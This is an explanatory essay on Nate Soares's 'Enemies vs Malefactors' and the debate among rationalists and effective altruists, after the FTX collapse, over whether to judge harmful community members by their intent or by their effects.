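# Enemies and malefactors: Nate Soares on judging harmful people by their effects

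## The FTX collapse and earlier writing on intent, 2017 to early 2023

*Enemies vs Malefactors*, an essay Nate Soares posted online on 28 February 2023, discusses how a community should treat members who do serious harm. Soares thinks that most of them don't intend harm, or at least wouldn't admit it even to themselves, and that the community should still defend itself by warning others about them, excluding them and refusing their money. He uses the old word "malefactor" for someone with a pattern of ill effects, whatever their intent, and reserves "enemy" for someone with explicit ill intent, such as a spy.

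Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He posted the essay on LessWrong and on the effective altruism (EA) movement's forum, and was writing for both communities. LessWrong is a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who want to reason more accurately, and its regulars often call themselves rationalists. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many people belong to both groups, and around San Francisco Bay they have shared offices, houses and friends.

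### FTX and the argument over motive

The case many people had in mind was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange in the Bahamas that Sam Bankman-Fried had started in 2019. He also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm he had co-founded two years earlier. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November both companies filed for bankruptcy. About $8 billion was missing. The CFTC (2022), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that Alameda had routinely mixed FTX customers' assets with its own, and that Bankman-Fried had directed FTX staff to write code that let Alameda withdraw billions of dollars of customers' assets. According to the SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, some of the money went to venture investments, real estate and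 political donations. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous donor. Noor Al-Sibai wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the "Ethics Stuff" Was "Mostly a Front"* that his public persona rested on being a new, ethical type of crypto executive. His FTX Future Fund had committed $160 million in grants and investments by September 2022, and its staff resigned together in the week of the collapse. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that effective altruists had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years. He added that if Bankman-Fried misused customers' money, "he must have thought he was above such considerations."

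That was already a theory about Bankman-Fried's mind, and people soon offered rival ones. On 16 November Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist involved in effective altruism, published an interview she had conducted with him over Twitter messages. Molly White's *The FTX trial, day eleven* reproduces parts of it. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He answered, "yeah. I mean that's not *all* of it. but it's a lot." He said his public support for regulation had been "just PR". But he also told her, in a passage that the website Uproxx quoted, that he hadn't meant to do anything sketchy and that "each individual decision seemed fine".

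Members of the EA Forum argued over these lines in a long thread, *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*. Much of the disagreement was about what Bankman-Fried meant by "the ethics stuff". Because Piper had just asked about his earlier statements that there are things one must not do even for the greater good, some readers thought he was disowning only those limits. They saw him as a naive utilitarian who still wanted to do as much good as possible and treated rules against lying and stealing as something to recite in public. Others thought he meant effective altruism as a whole, and that he had used the movement to launder his reputation. A few thought he was simply incompetent. According to press reports, however, only four people knew that customers' money had gone to Alameda, which looks more like concealment than incompetence.

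One participant thought it was worth finding out whether Bankman-Fried was a sincere believer or a con man, because that would determine what the movement should change. It needed to look hard at its own ideas if they had led a sincere believer to fraud, but at how it chose its friends if a con man had fooled it. Others in the thread rejected this choice. One pointed out that Stalin had strong psychopathic traits and had also risked his life for communism. Another thought that Bankman-Fried might have wanted to improve the world and also been a narcissistic liar, and warned that people who are sure of their own good intentions stop limiting their own behaviour. The opening post of another thread, *SBF interview with Tiffany Fong*, expressed a similar view.

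The interview could not have settled any of this, because Bankman-Fried was telling Piper that he had misled earlier interviewers, which was a reason to doubt the rest of what he told her. Two weeks later he said at a New York Times conference, "I didn't ever try to commit fraud on anyone," according to Vice's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This* (2022).

### Intent without malice

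Soares had also started an earlier argument about bad intent among rationalists and effective altruists with *Assuming Positive Intent*, a post on his blog from about 2017. In it, he told friends who had begun to suspect that the people they were arguing with meant them ill to distrust that suspicion. He wrote that it is easy to see someone do something you would only do out of malice and conclude that they must be malicious, when they merely think differently from you. He argued that in small communities with a lot of trust, almost everyone is almost always trying to do what they think is good. Being able to count on this is a public good, he thought, and each accusation of ill intent erodes it. He granted that good intentions often lead to bad results, but some of his friends had hinted that causing bad results is just as bad as meaning to and deserves similar treatment, which he called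 "very wrong". He argued that two people can talk through a mistake of judgement, but usually stop talking once one of them sees the other as an adversary.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger who had been criticising EA organisations for misleading publicity, replied in 2017 with *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*. He described a third possibility between wanting to deceive and making an honest mistake, in which a person follows incentives that reward distortion. His example is a company that tests versions of its marketing against each other and keeps whichever brings in the most customers, without asking why it works. The procedure doesn't select for truth, and most of the things one could claim about a product are false, so the company ends up telling whatever falsehood sells best without anyone needing to decide to lie.

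Bad intent in this sense is a tendency in how someone acts, which outsiders can observe. When Hoffman criticised organisations, people often replied that the organisations had never held a secret meeting and decided to lie. He thought this was irrelevant, because anyone can read what an organisation publishes and see which way it distorts the truth. He added that a community that waits for unambiguous evidence before defending itself should expect more of this behaviour.

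In the comments, a reader argued for suspicion on the grounds that failing to suspect a swindler can ruin you, while suspecting an honest person usually does less harm. The same reader would not have been surprised if the best level of suspicion were three times the actual share of bad actors. Another commenter, G Gordon Worley III, agreed that evolution favours jumpiness but thought modern life so safe that jumpiness may now do more harm than good. Under the LessWrong copy of *Bad Intent Is a Disposition, Not a Feeling*, someone warned that people have always said bad things about their rivals, and that an accusation of bad faith is attractive because it needs so little evidence.

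Hoffman had also written that "mens rea is not really a thing", and a reader who had practised criminal law took him up on it. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that the prosecution must prove for most crimes, on top of the act itself. Much American law follows the Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962, which grades it in four steps. Suppose that a brick falls from a roof and kills a passer-by:

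- Purpose: the builder threw it in order to hit him.
- Knowledge: the builder only wanted to be rid of the brick, but was practically certain that it would hit him.
- Recklessness: the builder was tossing bricks into a busy street, aware that one might hit somebody, and carried on.
- Negligence: the builder stacked the bricks loosely at the edge and never thought about the street, though any careful builder would have.

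The lawyer observed that most people take "bad intent" to mean purpose, but the law can blame a person for any of the four. A negligent builder, for example, never has a guilty thought. The lawyer overstated the case by adding that every crime must specify a guilty mind. Some offences carry strict liability, which means the act alone is enough. In many places, a driver with a faulty speedometer is still guilty of speeding. Strict liability is the closest criminal law comes to judging people purely by what they do, and legislatures mostly keep it for minor and regulatory offences.

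Hoffman partly conceded the point. He replied that courts cannot know what someone is thinking, so they compare conduct with what a reasonable person acting in good faith would have done, and that people who argue with one another should do the same because self-deception is so common. The lawyer answered that this describes civil law better than criminal law, and that whether a conversation is worth continuing depends on the other person's real intentions. Alexander Gordon-Brown objected to the vocabulary, arguing that people need a phrase for the partner who cheats and then covers it up, and that stretching "bad intent" to milder cases extends the same condemnation to them.

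Zack M. Davis (2020), in *Algorithmic Intent*, proposed to speak of "algorithmic intent" wherever behaviour systematically steers towards some outcome, whatever the person consciously thinks. He argues that if someone's actions keep producing results that suit them, even as circumstances change, then something in that person is selecting the actions, because coincidence doesn't explain the pattern. By contrast, someone who forgets to carry the one and makes 143 plus 28 come to 161 gains nothing by it, and says "oops" when a friend points it out. A father who means to talk calmly with his teenage son but "loses control" and makes threats tends to do so precisely when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. Davis also describes a player who found a loophole in an online game and was sincerely outraged when the administrators called it cheating. The player remembered only later having told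 teammates, on first finding the loophole, to keep it from the administrators.

The main objection came from the LessWrong commenter Viliam, who suggested that on so broad a definition, a pale-skinned man "intends" to get more vitamin D from the sun even if he has never heard of vitamin D. Careless readers, Viliam added, will take the word in its ordinary sense and assign blame. Said Achmiz answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, under which one should speak of intent only where treating behaviour as aimed at a goal makes it much simpler to describe. This rules out the vitamin D example but does much less about the blame, because the father and the gamer easily pass Achmiz's test and are the sort of people listeners will condemn. Another commenter, gjm, added that people mostly use "intent" about humans, so a definition that blurs the human cases to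 include fireflies and computer programs (Davis discusses both) is not obviously an improvement.

Davis had expected some of this. He thought it plausible that his usage would let people make bitter accusations that nobody could easily disprove, calling each other "algorithmic" liars. He answered that someone who aims only at true beliefs must judge a description by how well it compresses the facts, not by the social harm it does. That is a strange answer for a community that has to decide whom to trust, as several commenters told him.

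### What Soares knew about Bankman-Fried

Three weeks before *Enemies vs Malefactors*, Soares (2023) published *A personal reflection on SBF*, an account of his dealings with Bankman-Fried that he had mostly written in the days after the collapse. He says he found Bankman-Fried pleasant company. They had argued about decision theory at a party, and Alameda had started out in the offices below MIRI's. Ben West (2023), a former Alameda employee, estimates in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that about half of the company's employees, including him, quit in early 2018. Several of Soares's friends felt burned. Soares offered sympathy but didn't ask for details, partly because he has a policy of ignoring community drama and partly because he thought Alameda was defunct.

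Late in 2020 one of these friends told Soares more, and Soares got the impression that Bankman-Fried was "unfair, socially ruthless, and willing to betray handshake agreements." He urged the friend to speak out and promised support. The friend had already told various people in the community, to no effect; some had replied that if there were going to be sociopaths in power, they might as well be EA sociopaths. The friend also asked whether it would be good or bad if Bankman-Fried became very successful. Soares guessed it would be good, because he took the question to be whether Bankman-Fried was secretly selfish, and he didn't think he was.

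These warnings were about character, not theft. A few days before the bankruptcy, a cryptocurrency trader asked Soares directly whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money, and Soares said he would be pretty surprised. He is glad he was asked, because he suspects he would otherwise remember having suspicions he never had. He had already remembered one conversation too favorably to himself. He recalled offering to back his friend, but had forgotten, until the friend reminded him, that he had also argued that power in Bankman-Fried's hands was probably good for the world.

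The error that bothers Soares most is one of reasoning. He had reports that Bankman-Fried mistreated people and an impression that Bankman-Fried wanted to do good, and he ended up unsure because he weighed one against the other. Soares compares this to having strong evidence that Mars is in the east and nearly as strong evidence that it is in the west, and says the right response is to ask whether Mars moves rather than subtract one body of evidence from the other. Both of his pieces of evidence fit a person who did harm even while pursuing good, and who would do more harm the more he succeeded. When Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, Soares let that weigh against his friends' stories too, though it had no bearing on them.

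In the comments, a reader called ESRogs said the first warning came before the walkout, in the way Bankman-Fried left his previous employer and recruited young traders it had hoped to hire. An anonymous commenter, who withheld a fuller account for legal reasons, thought the truth was closest to "we had a bunch of hints that we failed to assemble".

In February 2023, Soares still believed that Bankman-Fried had probably meant well, and that Bankman-Fried's altruism may have made it easier for him to excuse himself. Soares blamed his own failure on a reflex that also appears in *Assuming Positive Intent*. When people call someone evil, he gets defensive and argues that the person is merely broken. In doing so with Bankman-Fried, he "entirely missed the point that broken people can also be dangerous."

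## The argument of the February 2023 post

In *Enemies vs Malefactors*, Soares turns that admission into general advice. He begins with the dispute over Bankman-Fried's motives and reduces it to two theories, which he says he exaggerates. In the first, Bankman-Fried was a conscious exploiter who planned to take money from people he considered fools. In the second, he was committed to doing good and was at worst ruthless with individuals, foolish about regulation and guilty of some technical crimes.

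Soares's third theory is that reality doesn't divide cleanly into malice and negligence. Someone can exploit a community while telling himself stories that justify everything he does. On this theory, people rely on a false choice when they settle questions of intent with Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should never attribute to malice what stupidity explains well enough.

Set out in order, the argument has eight steps:

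1. *Observation.* When a member does serious harm, the community argues over whether the person meant it. Soares had been through this a few times. He counts two dramatic cases but names only Bankman-Fried's.
2. *Guess.* People care about the answer because they have one way of dealing with someone malicious and quite another for someone foolish or reckless.
3. *Guess.* Most people who exploit a community are not malicious even in their private thoughts. They follow incentives towards what the community can give them, and believe their own justifications.
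4. *Guess.* This may be because people are good at reading intent, so conscious malice tends to give itself away.
5. *Observation, from memory.* The harmful people in Soares's communities did not conveniently cross an obvious line, though the worst of them gave warning signs that look plain in hindsight.
6. *Inference.* A community that saves its stronger defences for malicious people will miss most of the harm.
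7. *Recommendation.* It should use those defences against people with a pattern of harm, and worry less about what they intended.
8. *Recommendation.* It should adopt a separate word for such people.

Soares credits the third theory partly to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He credits the blogger Aella with most of the point that communities should admit that bad actors often mean well and build processes that can deal with them anyway. Aella had once spent time with a group whose leader kept hurting people, though nobody then regarded the group as a cult. Its members explained the damage away by saying "He means well."

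### How someone exploits a group while meaning well

Soares suggests a mechanism in a parenthesis that starts with "perhaps". People pick up one another's intentions from many small signals, so someone who consciously plans to fleece his friends risks giving himself away. Someone who believes his own excuses has much less to hide. He may sincerely try to live by the group's values, admit some of his faults and say he is working on them, and still drift towards what the group offers, such as money, reputation or young partners. Soares thinks people can half-consciously shape their own thinking so that it doesn't arouse suspicion. Their explanations may each sound reasonable, but they don't quite match from one setting to another.

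The biologist Robert Trivers had suggested something similar in 1976. If people are good at spotting liars, evolution should favour some self-deception, because a person who doesn't know he is lying won't show it. One reader of Soares's post was still puzzled that people care so much about conscious malice if it is rare, since evolution should have made them good at telling good allies from bad ones. Another reader saw no contradiction, because the ability to read intentions evolves in competition with the ability to hide them, in this case by not having them consciously.

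People may not read intent as well as Soares supposes. In laboratory studies, people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Friends who have watched someone for years may do better than strangers. But if they don't, conscious exploiters have little need to deceive themselves, and communities probably contain more of them than Soares expects.

Soares concedes that the description also fits too many people. Mild versions apply to almost everyone, since most people follow incentives without noticing and have some convenient blind spots, and he says he isn't sure how to sharpen it. He thinks the disastrous cases differ in degree. The distortion in them was strong enough to produce the warning signs, but someone hearing the person's private thoughts would still find no stark divide between malice and good faith. This may be what he means in a note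 at the top of the post, where he describes it as partly common wisdom and partly "another deeper point that I mostly failed to communicate." He never says what the deeper point was, but the advice to watch what people do is the common wisdom.

If the difference is only one of degree, the warning signs matter a great deal, and hindsight is a poor guide to them. After a disaster, people remember the signs that came before it but have no reason to count the harmless people who showed the same signs.

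### The comparison with misleading journalism

Soares compares harmful community members to misleading journalists, borrowing from *The Media Very Rarely Lies*, an essay the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published in December 2022. Alexander argues there, and in a follow-up a week later on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, that news outlets often deceive people but very rarely make up facts. They report the true facts they want readers to think about and leave out facts that would give context. He thinks this is as true of Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy site, as of the *New York Times*.

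Readers had sent Alexander counterexamples, and he argued that none of them worked. One was an Infowars article claiming that, according to the FBI, nobody had died at Sandy Hook, the Connecticut school where a gunman killed 26 people in 2012. The FBI's crime statistics did list no murders there that year, because they rely on reports from local police and the state police had investigated the shooting. Infowars took a true and easily explained fact and encouraged its readers to conclude that the government had faked a massacre. Alexander calls this deceptive and repugnant, but not fabrication.

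Some journalists do fabricate stories. Josh Owens, a former Infowars employee, admitted to making up stories about Islamic law in the United States. "The information did not meet our expectations, so we made it up," he wrote (quoted in Political Wire, 2019). Alexander mostly checked whether an article's sources existed and had said what the article reported, so he could easily miss cases like this, where a reporter invents what he saw. One confession doesn't refute "very rarely", however, and Soares notes that people do sometimes make things up.

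Soares argues that readers who guard only against outright lies will miss most of the harm, because the most misleading stories often contain no lies. He thinks they will probably also be unfair, calling the other side's slanted story a lie while excusing an equally slanted one from their own, because people are quicker to see bad intentions in their opponents. He would rather people raised their guard against truth-bending itself than called everyone who does it a liar. He sees the temptation to make that accusation, since it would bring out stronger defences, but he thinks it would usually be false.

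Even then, Soares doesn't want them to raise it against every case. He imagines someone whose mother disapproves of their dating blue-eyed people. When she asks whether they have stopped, they say yes, because they happen not to be dating anyone. This also bends the truth, but Soares thinks it deserves no strong response.

Alexander, writing about censorship, drew a different conclusion from the same premise. Most misinformation doesn't come from bad outlets making things up, so a censor can't simply ban falsehoods. The censor has to judge which true facts are important and which sources deserve trust, and Alexander thinks such judgements are much easier to corrupt than a ban on falsehoods. The lack of a bright line makes him more wary of enforcement, whereas Soares wants communities to enforce more despite it. A community that stops inviting someone to its events has far less power than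 a censor, but it has to make the same kind of judgement, so Alexander's worry applies to it too.

The two writers agree more about why people want a bright line. Alexander suspects that it comforts them, because if only liars spread conspiracy theories, anyone who doesn't lie can stop worrying about being wrong.

The analogy has a weakness that Soares doesn't discuss. Someone with access to a newspaper's sources can check whether it invented a fact, but whether a person meant harm depends on what that person was thinking. Alexander's essay therefore supports Soares's advice not to wait for an outright lie or theft, but it gives much less support to the idea that people who lie or steal seldom think they are doing so.

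### Enemies, malefactors and maleficence

Soares describes malefactors as people who seem to leave "a trail of misery in their wake", or who have a history of recklessness or a pattern of negligence. This description requires a pattern, so one bad act doesn't make a person a malefactor. The word comes from the Latin for someone who does harm. It is his best suggestion, though he doesn't love it.

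Soares says that enemies, who have explicit ill intent, also exist. They include spies, traitors, and people who consciously treat someone else as a device for extracting money or information. He doesn't expect most of a community's bad actors to be like that. He uses "maleficence" to mean a malefactor's state of mind, which may or may not be malevolent.

He recommends that communities treat discussions of whether someone is malicious as "recreation", unless there is documentary evidence that the person is a spy or traitor, or the person openly identifies as an enemy. Courts may care about a guilty mind after the harm is done, but a community mainly needs to know what the person is likely to do, and many kinds of very bad behaviour require no malice.

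Soares tells communities to stop arguing about what is in someone's mind, but he also says that maleficence, a mental state, should trigger their defences. This advice is consistent only if outsiders infer maleficence from a record of behaviour, as Hoffman and Davis did with their versions of intent, rather than looking for it in the person's feelings.

Motive is also evidence about what someone will do next, so anyone who wants to predict behaviour has a reason to consider it. A con man whose scheme has failed will probably try another, while a reckless manager might do no further harm once somebody else keeps the accounts. Habryka grants part of this. A few weeks after the post, while criticising another prominent effective altruist in an EA Forum thread that includes the question *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he explained why he avoided saying whether people were well-intentioned.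 He thought it quite plausible that Bankman-Fried had been. Knowing this might help to predict the details of Bankman-Fried's behaviour, he wrote, but it shouldn't much change how the community relates to him. This position is easier to defend than calling the question recreation, because it requires only that learning the motive seldom changes the decision once someone has a record of serious harm.

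### Whether harmful people usually mean well

Soares says he would "bet" that most people who harm a community are not malicious, but he offers little evidence. In the same thread, Habryka adds that everyone he has come across in the effective altruist or rationalist communities who caused harm had a compelling inner story about being well-intentioned. But Habryka could only infer those inner stories from what people said and did, and a competent con man would have told him much the same. The cases people remember are also a skewed sample, because communities argue longest about people whose motives were unclear and spend little time on someone who came to one party and stole a laptop.

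Even Bankman-Fried's case remained in dispute. *Who is Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF) really*, a post written after his conviction by someone who had interviewed him for a podcast, weighs three theories. The first is that he sincerely believed in effective altruism and failed because of incompetence, bad luck and perhaps a crude calculation that breaking the rules would do more good. The second is that he believed in it but felt little guilt or empathy. The third is that he felt little guilt or empathy and his altruism was part of a long con.

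The theory that Bankman-Fried was a believer who felt little guilt shares with Soares's account the idea that a person with real ideals can do great harm, but the mechanism is different. Soares's malefactor needs stories in which his conduct is fine, and someone who feels little guilt has less need for them. If the theory is right, Bankman-Fried's case supports the advice to beware of well-meaning people but not Soares's account of how they go wrong.

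The verdict raises another problem for the post. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the jury must have rejected the idea that Bankman-Fried was merely careless. It didn't have to decide whether he thought of himself as exploiting anyone, and a man can deceive his customers on purpose while believing that it is for the best. But taking customers' deposits crosses one of the clearest lines in finance, and hardly anyone knew he had done it. Soares says it is tempting, but usually wrong, to imagine a bad actor who secretly crosses a bright line, and Bankman-Fried fits that description. Soares's wording leaves him some room, since he says only that past bad actors "didn't cross those bright red lines in a convenient fashion", and effective altruists couldn't see that Bankman-Fried had crossed one until the money was gone.

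These doubts weaken the premise more than the recommendation, which hardly depends on the premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 people who harm a community are consciously malicious, and that its members can recognise the malice in a third of those 90. If they defend themselves only against malice they recognise, they will stop 30 of the 100. If only 10 in 100 are malicious, they will stop about three. Defending only against recognised malice works much worse when malice is rare, but it works badly in both cases, because a well-hidden enemy looks just like a sincere malefactor.

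A commenter on *Who is Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF) really* made a similar point about investing. Working out the psychology of someone who may be trying to trick you is much harder than knowing what returns are possible at a given risk. An investor offered returns that are too good to be true can stay away without knowing why a professed altruist would promise them.

Soares's premise that harmful people often lack malicious intent affects how a community looks for them. People who expect malice will question a suspect's motives and try to catch him in a lie, but neither works well on someone who believes what he is saying.

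Soares says he doesn't know how a community should put his advice into practice. He warns that stronger defences would hurt many people wrongly treated as harmful (false positives), and might not do much about the harmful people a community currently misses (false negatives). He also doesn't say how much harm makes a pattern, who should judge it, or whether a quiet warning to a friend requires as much evidence as a public ban. Asking about intent, though flawed, let a community excuse most people most of the time. If almost everyone is a little self-serving and intent no longer counts, the community needs another way to decide whom to leave alone.

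## Replies from readers, 2023 to 2025

Four hours after Soares posted *Enemies vs Malefactors* on the EA Forum, Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist, agreed in a reply that communities should judge people mostly by their effects. But he thought communities had better reasons to care about intentions than that they are "fun to debate," as Soares had put it.

Kaufman's first reason for considering intentions is that when someone with good intentions does harm, or starts out well and becomes corrupted, other well-meaning people can study how it happened and avoid doing the same. They learn much less from someone who had bad intentions from the start. His second reason applies when someone is only showing warning signs. A person who means well but acts badly may need a warning, or may have missed something that a friend can point out, whereas a person with bad intentions "should probably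 just be kicked out." Kaufman granted that one can't always tell the two apart.

"I agree; thanks for the nuance," Soares answered. He was conceding more than his tone suggests, because the post had called discussions of motive recreation. If motive helps decide whether a community warns or expels someone, then finding out the motive is part of dealing with that person.

Kaufman pointed readers to an example that Richard Korzekwa had given on LessWrong. Korzekwa once raced bicycles with a man who did very unsporting things to get ahead. Once, a rival team's rider shared some water with him, and he tossed the half-full bottle into a ditch. He got a severe penalty and nearly lost his place on the team, but the person deciding was so astonished that he talked to the man first. The man had known he was being an asshole but not how badly he was breaking the norms. He seemed genuinely sorry, and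 he behaved much better afterwards. Korzekwa thought the team had also learned that a newcomer could get through most of a college season without understanding norms that everyone else took for granted.

This man's problem was ignorance of the rules, which a conversation can fix, but a team that looked only at his record might have thrown him out. Soares was more worried about people who know a community's values and have a story in which they are living up to them.

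Another reader argued that such people often can't change, however kindly someone explains the problem, and called this "one of the saddest things about life." Some respond to feedback with contempt. Others might improve slightly after hundreds of hours of help, but those hours would do far more good spent on almost anyone else. As evidence, the reader said that therapy seldom works for narcissistic personality disorder, a lasting pattern of grandiosity and need for admiration. The reader also recalled a figure of about 80% improvement for borderline personality disorder in people who aren't also narcissistic, so the argument doesn't justify giving up on everyone, and few people who harm a community have a diagnosis anyway.

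Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubted that anyone's intentions stay fixed. He thought wealth, fame and power can corrupt people very quickly, so Bankman-Fried with $20 billion may have had different values from Bankman-Fried with less than $100,000. He advised effective altruists to be more guarded whenever one of their own suddenly becomes rich or famous. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit Bankman-Fried especially well, because staff walked out of Alameda before he had billions.

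### Tests that don't require mind reading

Soares had said that he didn't know how to put his advice into practice, and several readers tried to help. Davis, commenting on the LessWrong copy, turned his idea of algorithmic intent into a test of how behaviour responds to correction. If someone stops making a mistake after being corrected, it was probably honest. If the "mistake" continues despite correction and keeps producing outcomes that benefit the person, it is probably intentional in Davis's sense.

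Someone asked whether the benefit was essential, since tantrums at work rarely help the person throwing them but are hard to talk anyone out of. Davis said it wasn't, and that steering was what mattered. He added that tantrums can help the person even if each one goes badly, because people give way to avoid the next one. If the test doesn't require a benefit, though, it is worse at telling a schemer from someone who just can't learn. The direction of the errors still helps, since a treasurer who is bad at arithmetic will sometimes shortchange himself.

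The test also requires somebody to make the correction and then wait to see whether the harm happens again, which is fine for rudeness but not for a theft of $8 billion.

Another commenter proposed telling the person about the harm and watching the response. A friend who keeps hurting you by accident will apologise and try to stop. If the attempt fails, you can say so and try again, but if the friend insists that it can't really be hurting you, that is evidence of a bad friend. With strangers, the commenter would look at how many people have independently complained. You may well be right if only one person thinks you behaved badly, but you should doubt yourself if everyone you have been in that situation with thinks so. A responsible person might then say, "I still disagree, but there is some chance that I'm wrong, so I'll accept these safeguards."

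The commenter expected some narcissists to reject the feedback outright, and some predators to agree and then quietly leave. The commenter suggested sending someone who looks sane but not powerful, because a proud offender is more likely to openly dismiss such a person. But an intelligent psychopath might respond exactly as an innocent person would. Sometimes it is better to say nothing, for instance if speaking would expose whoever complained or teach the offender to hide better.

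The proposal is hard to apply when an accusation may be false. An innocent person will also deny it, perhaps angrily, so a denial means little until the community is fairly sure of the facts. The commenter accepted this in passing, condemning the defiant narcissist only assuming that "our evidence is in fact good".

Davis's test also doesn't cover people who correct every mistake and then hurt somebody in a new way. Another reader filled this gap with a Facebook post about "Duncan-culture", its author's name for the norms he prefers. Duncan-culture is lenient about first offences. If friends are playing a game of punching one another on the shoulder and you punch someone who turns out to hate it, you aren't to blame unless you do it again. But if you keep fixing the cause and then hurting others in a different way, everyone tells you to stop the whole activity after about two rounds. The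 author had in mind a colleague who kept injuring people while trying to make them more rational, and who fixed each problem as it came up. He also described a man who had harmed each of his girlfriends in a different way, until the Berkeley community no longer trusted him to date any woman in it.

This is the most usable of the three suggestions, because it doesn't require a theory of the person's mind and it specifies what he must give up. It does need to allow for how much a person does, since someone who has run 200 events will have made more than three mistakes.

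### Witch hunts and labels

One reader asked what policy Soares was proposing and had trouble imagining how it "won't turn into a witch-hunt." Another answered that anyone who takes in Soares's message should become more worried about witch hunts, because well-meaning people join them too. This second reader added that history would look very different if the people who started or contributed to witch hunts had all meant harm.

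The number of harmless people a community hurts depends largely on how much evidence it requires before it acts. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, 20 of them malefactors (these numbers are invented). If it acts on a single complaint, it catches 16 malefactors, along with 49 harmless people who have annoyed somebody or been unlucky. If it waits for three independent complaints, it catches 10 malefactors and about two harmless people. If it waits for proof of malice, it catches only the four malefactors whose malice it can prove and misses the other 16.

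| What the community requires | Malefactors caught | Malefactors missed | Harmless people caught | Malefactors as a share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Three independent complaints | 10 | 10 | about 2 | 83% |
| Proof of malice | 4 | 16 | 0 | 100% |

Acting on one complaint catches only 5% of the harmless members, but there are so many harmless members that those caught outnumber the malefactors caught by three to one. This would be a terrible rule for bans, but it may be reasonable for a quiet conversation, which puts a harmless person through an awkward half hour.

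Waiting for three complaints works much better, but only if they are independent. If one angry member talks two friends into complaining, the community has one complaint that looks like three, and many of the 49 are at risk again. Waiting also harms people, because by the time the community acts against the 10 malefactors, each has probably hurt at least three people.

Some readers disliked the vocabulary. One thought "maleficent" sounds malevolent when applied to catastrophically incompetent people, and distrusted any label that comes with a prescribed response. Others suggested "destructive", "harmful", "toxic" or "problematic". Someone objected to nearly all of these, and particularly to "toxic", saying it condemns a person without explaining what they do or how it causes harm. A community could often describe what someone did instead of labeling them. "He has borrowed money from four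 of us and repaid none of it" is a better warning than "he is a malefactor", and he can dispute it if it's false.

Another reader wrote sarcastically that it was good there would be no difference between actual malefactors and people who merely look like them, and no cultural impressions for anyone to game, adding that any gaming would of course be unintentional. The joke uses Soares's own theory against him, because if people half-consciously shape themselves to avoid seeming malicious, they will also learn to avoid seeming like malefactors, perhaps by choosing victims who won't complain.

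But judging by intent invites gaming too, as an EA Forum commenter called ao pointed out. If people are more lenient towards selfish behaviour that comes with good intentions, everyone has an incentive to believe in their own good intentions, whether or not they behave well. Doctors have a related idea, "secondary gain", in which patients may unconsciously stay ill because, say, their spouse has started doing more housework. ao didn't think people should stop making allowances for others altogether. Still, good intentions are probably easier to fake than a harmless record, because believing something flattering about oneself is usually easier than hiding a string of injured people.

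A record helps only if people agree on what harm is. When one commenter proposed punishing bad actions without regard to mental states, another brought up abortion. One side thinks the other is murdering babies, and the other thinks its opponents are violating women's ownership of their own bodies. If monstrous effects are enough to justify punishment, each side has grounds for civil war. Soares's examples, fraud and sexual exploitation, don't raise this problem because almost everyone condemns them. A community that applied his advice to a political or doctrinal quarrel would soon run into the problem.

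### Is caring about intent Western?

Soares had cited the guilty mind in criminal law as a sign that humans care deeply about intent. One reader replied, "It's mostly Western culture that does this." If so, the habit of excusing people who mean well might be easier to change than Soares supposed.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. In the stories, a man hit someone, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions said whether he acted on purpose or by accident, and others gave him a motive to do it or to avoid doing it. Each participant heard four stories and rated how bad the act was, whether the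 man deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

Across all ten societies, intent or motive raised the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale about fivefold. The odds rose 20-fold for theft but only 1.5-fold for food taboos. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia, or on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

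So far this supports the commenter. But when the researchers varied a man's reasons for hitting someone, virtually every society, even the Yasawans, largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past the other man to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also made large allowances for insanity and for honest mistakes about the situation, but the Yasawans did not.

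One of the stories describes a man close to Soares's malefactor. He hits a weaker person to toughen him up and believes this is praiseworthy, though his community disagrees. None of the ten societies judged him more mildly than a man who simply hit somebody on purpose. A LessWrong reader had made a similar point about the law, that a company director who knowingly signs false accounts can't escape liability by saying it was for a vital cause. Westerners may forgive accidents more readily than other people do, but believing that one is in the right doesn't seem to be much of an excuse anywhere, at least when everyone knows what happened.

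The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubted that the answers were comparable. The Yasawans had given nearly the same mild rating to everything, and he suspected they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story also involved strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know one another. Clark Barrett, who led the study, conceded in reply that differences in how people understood the stories might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation.

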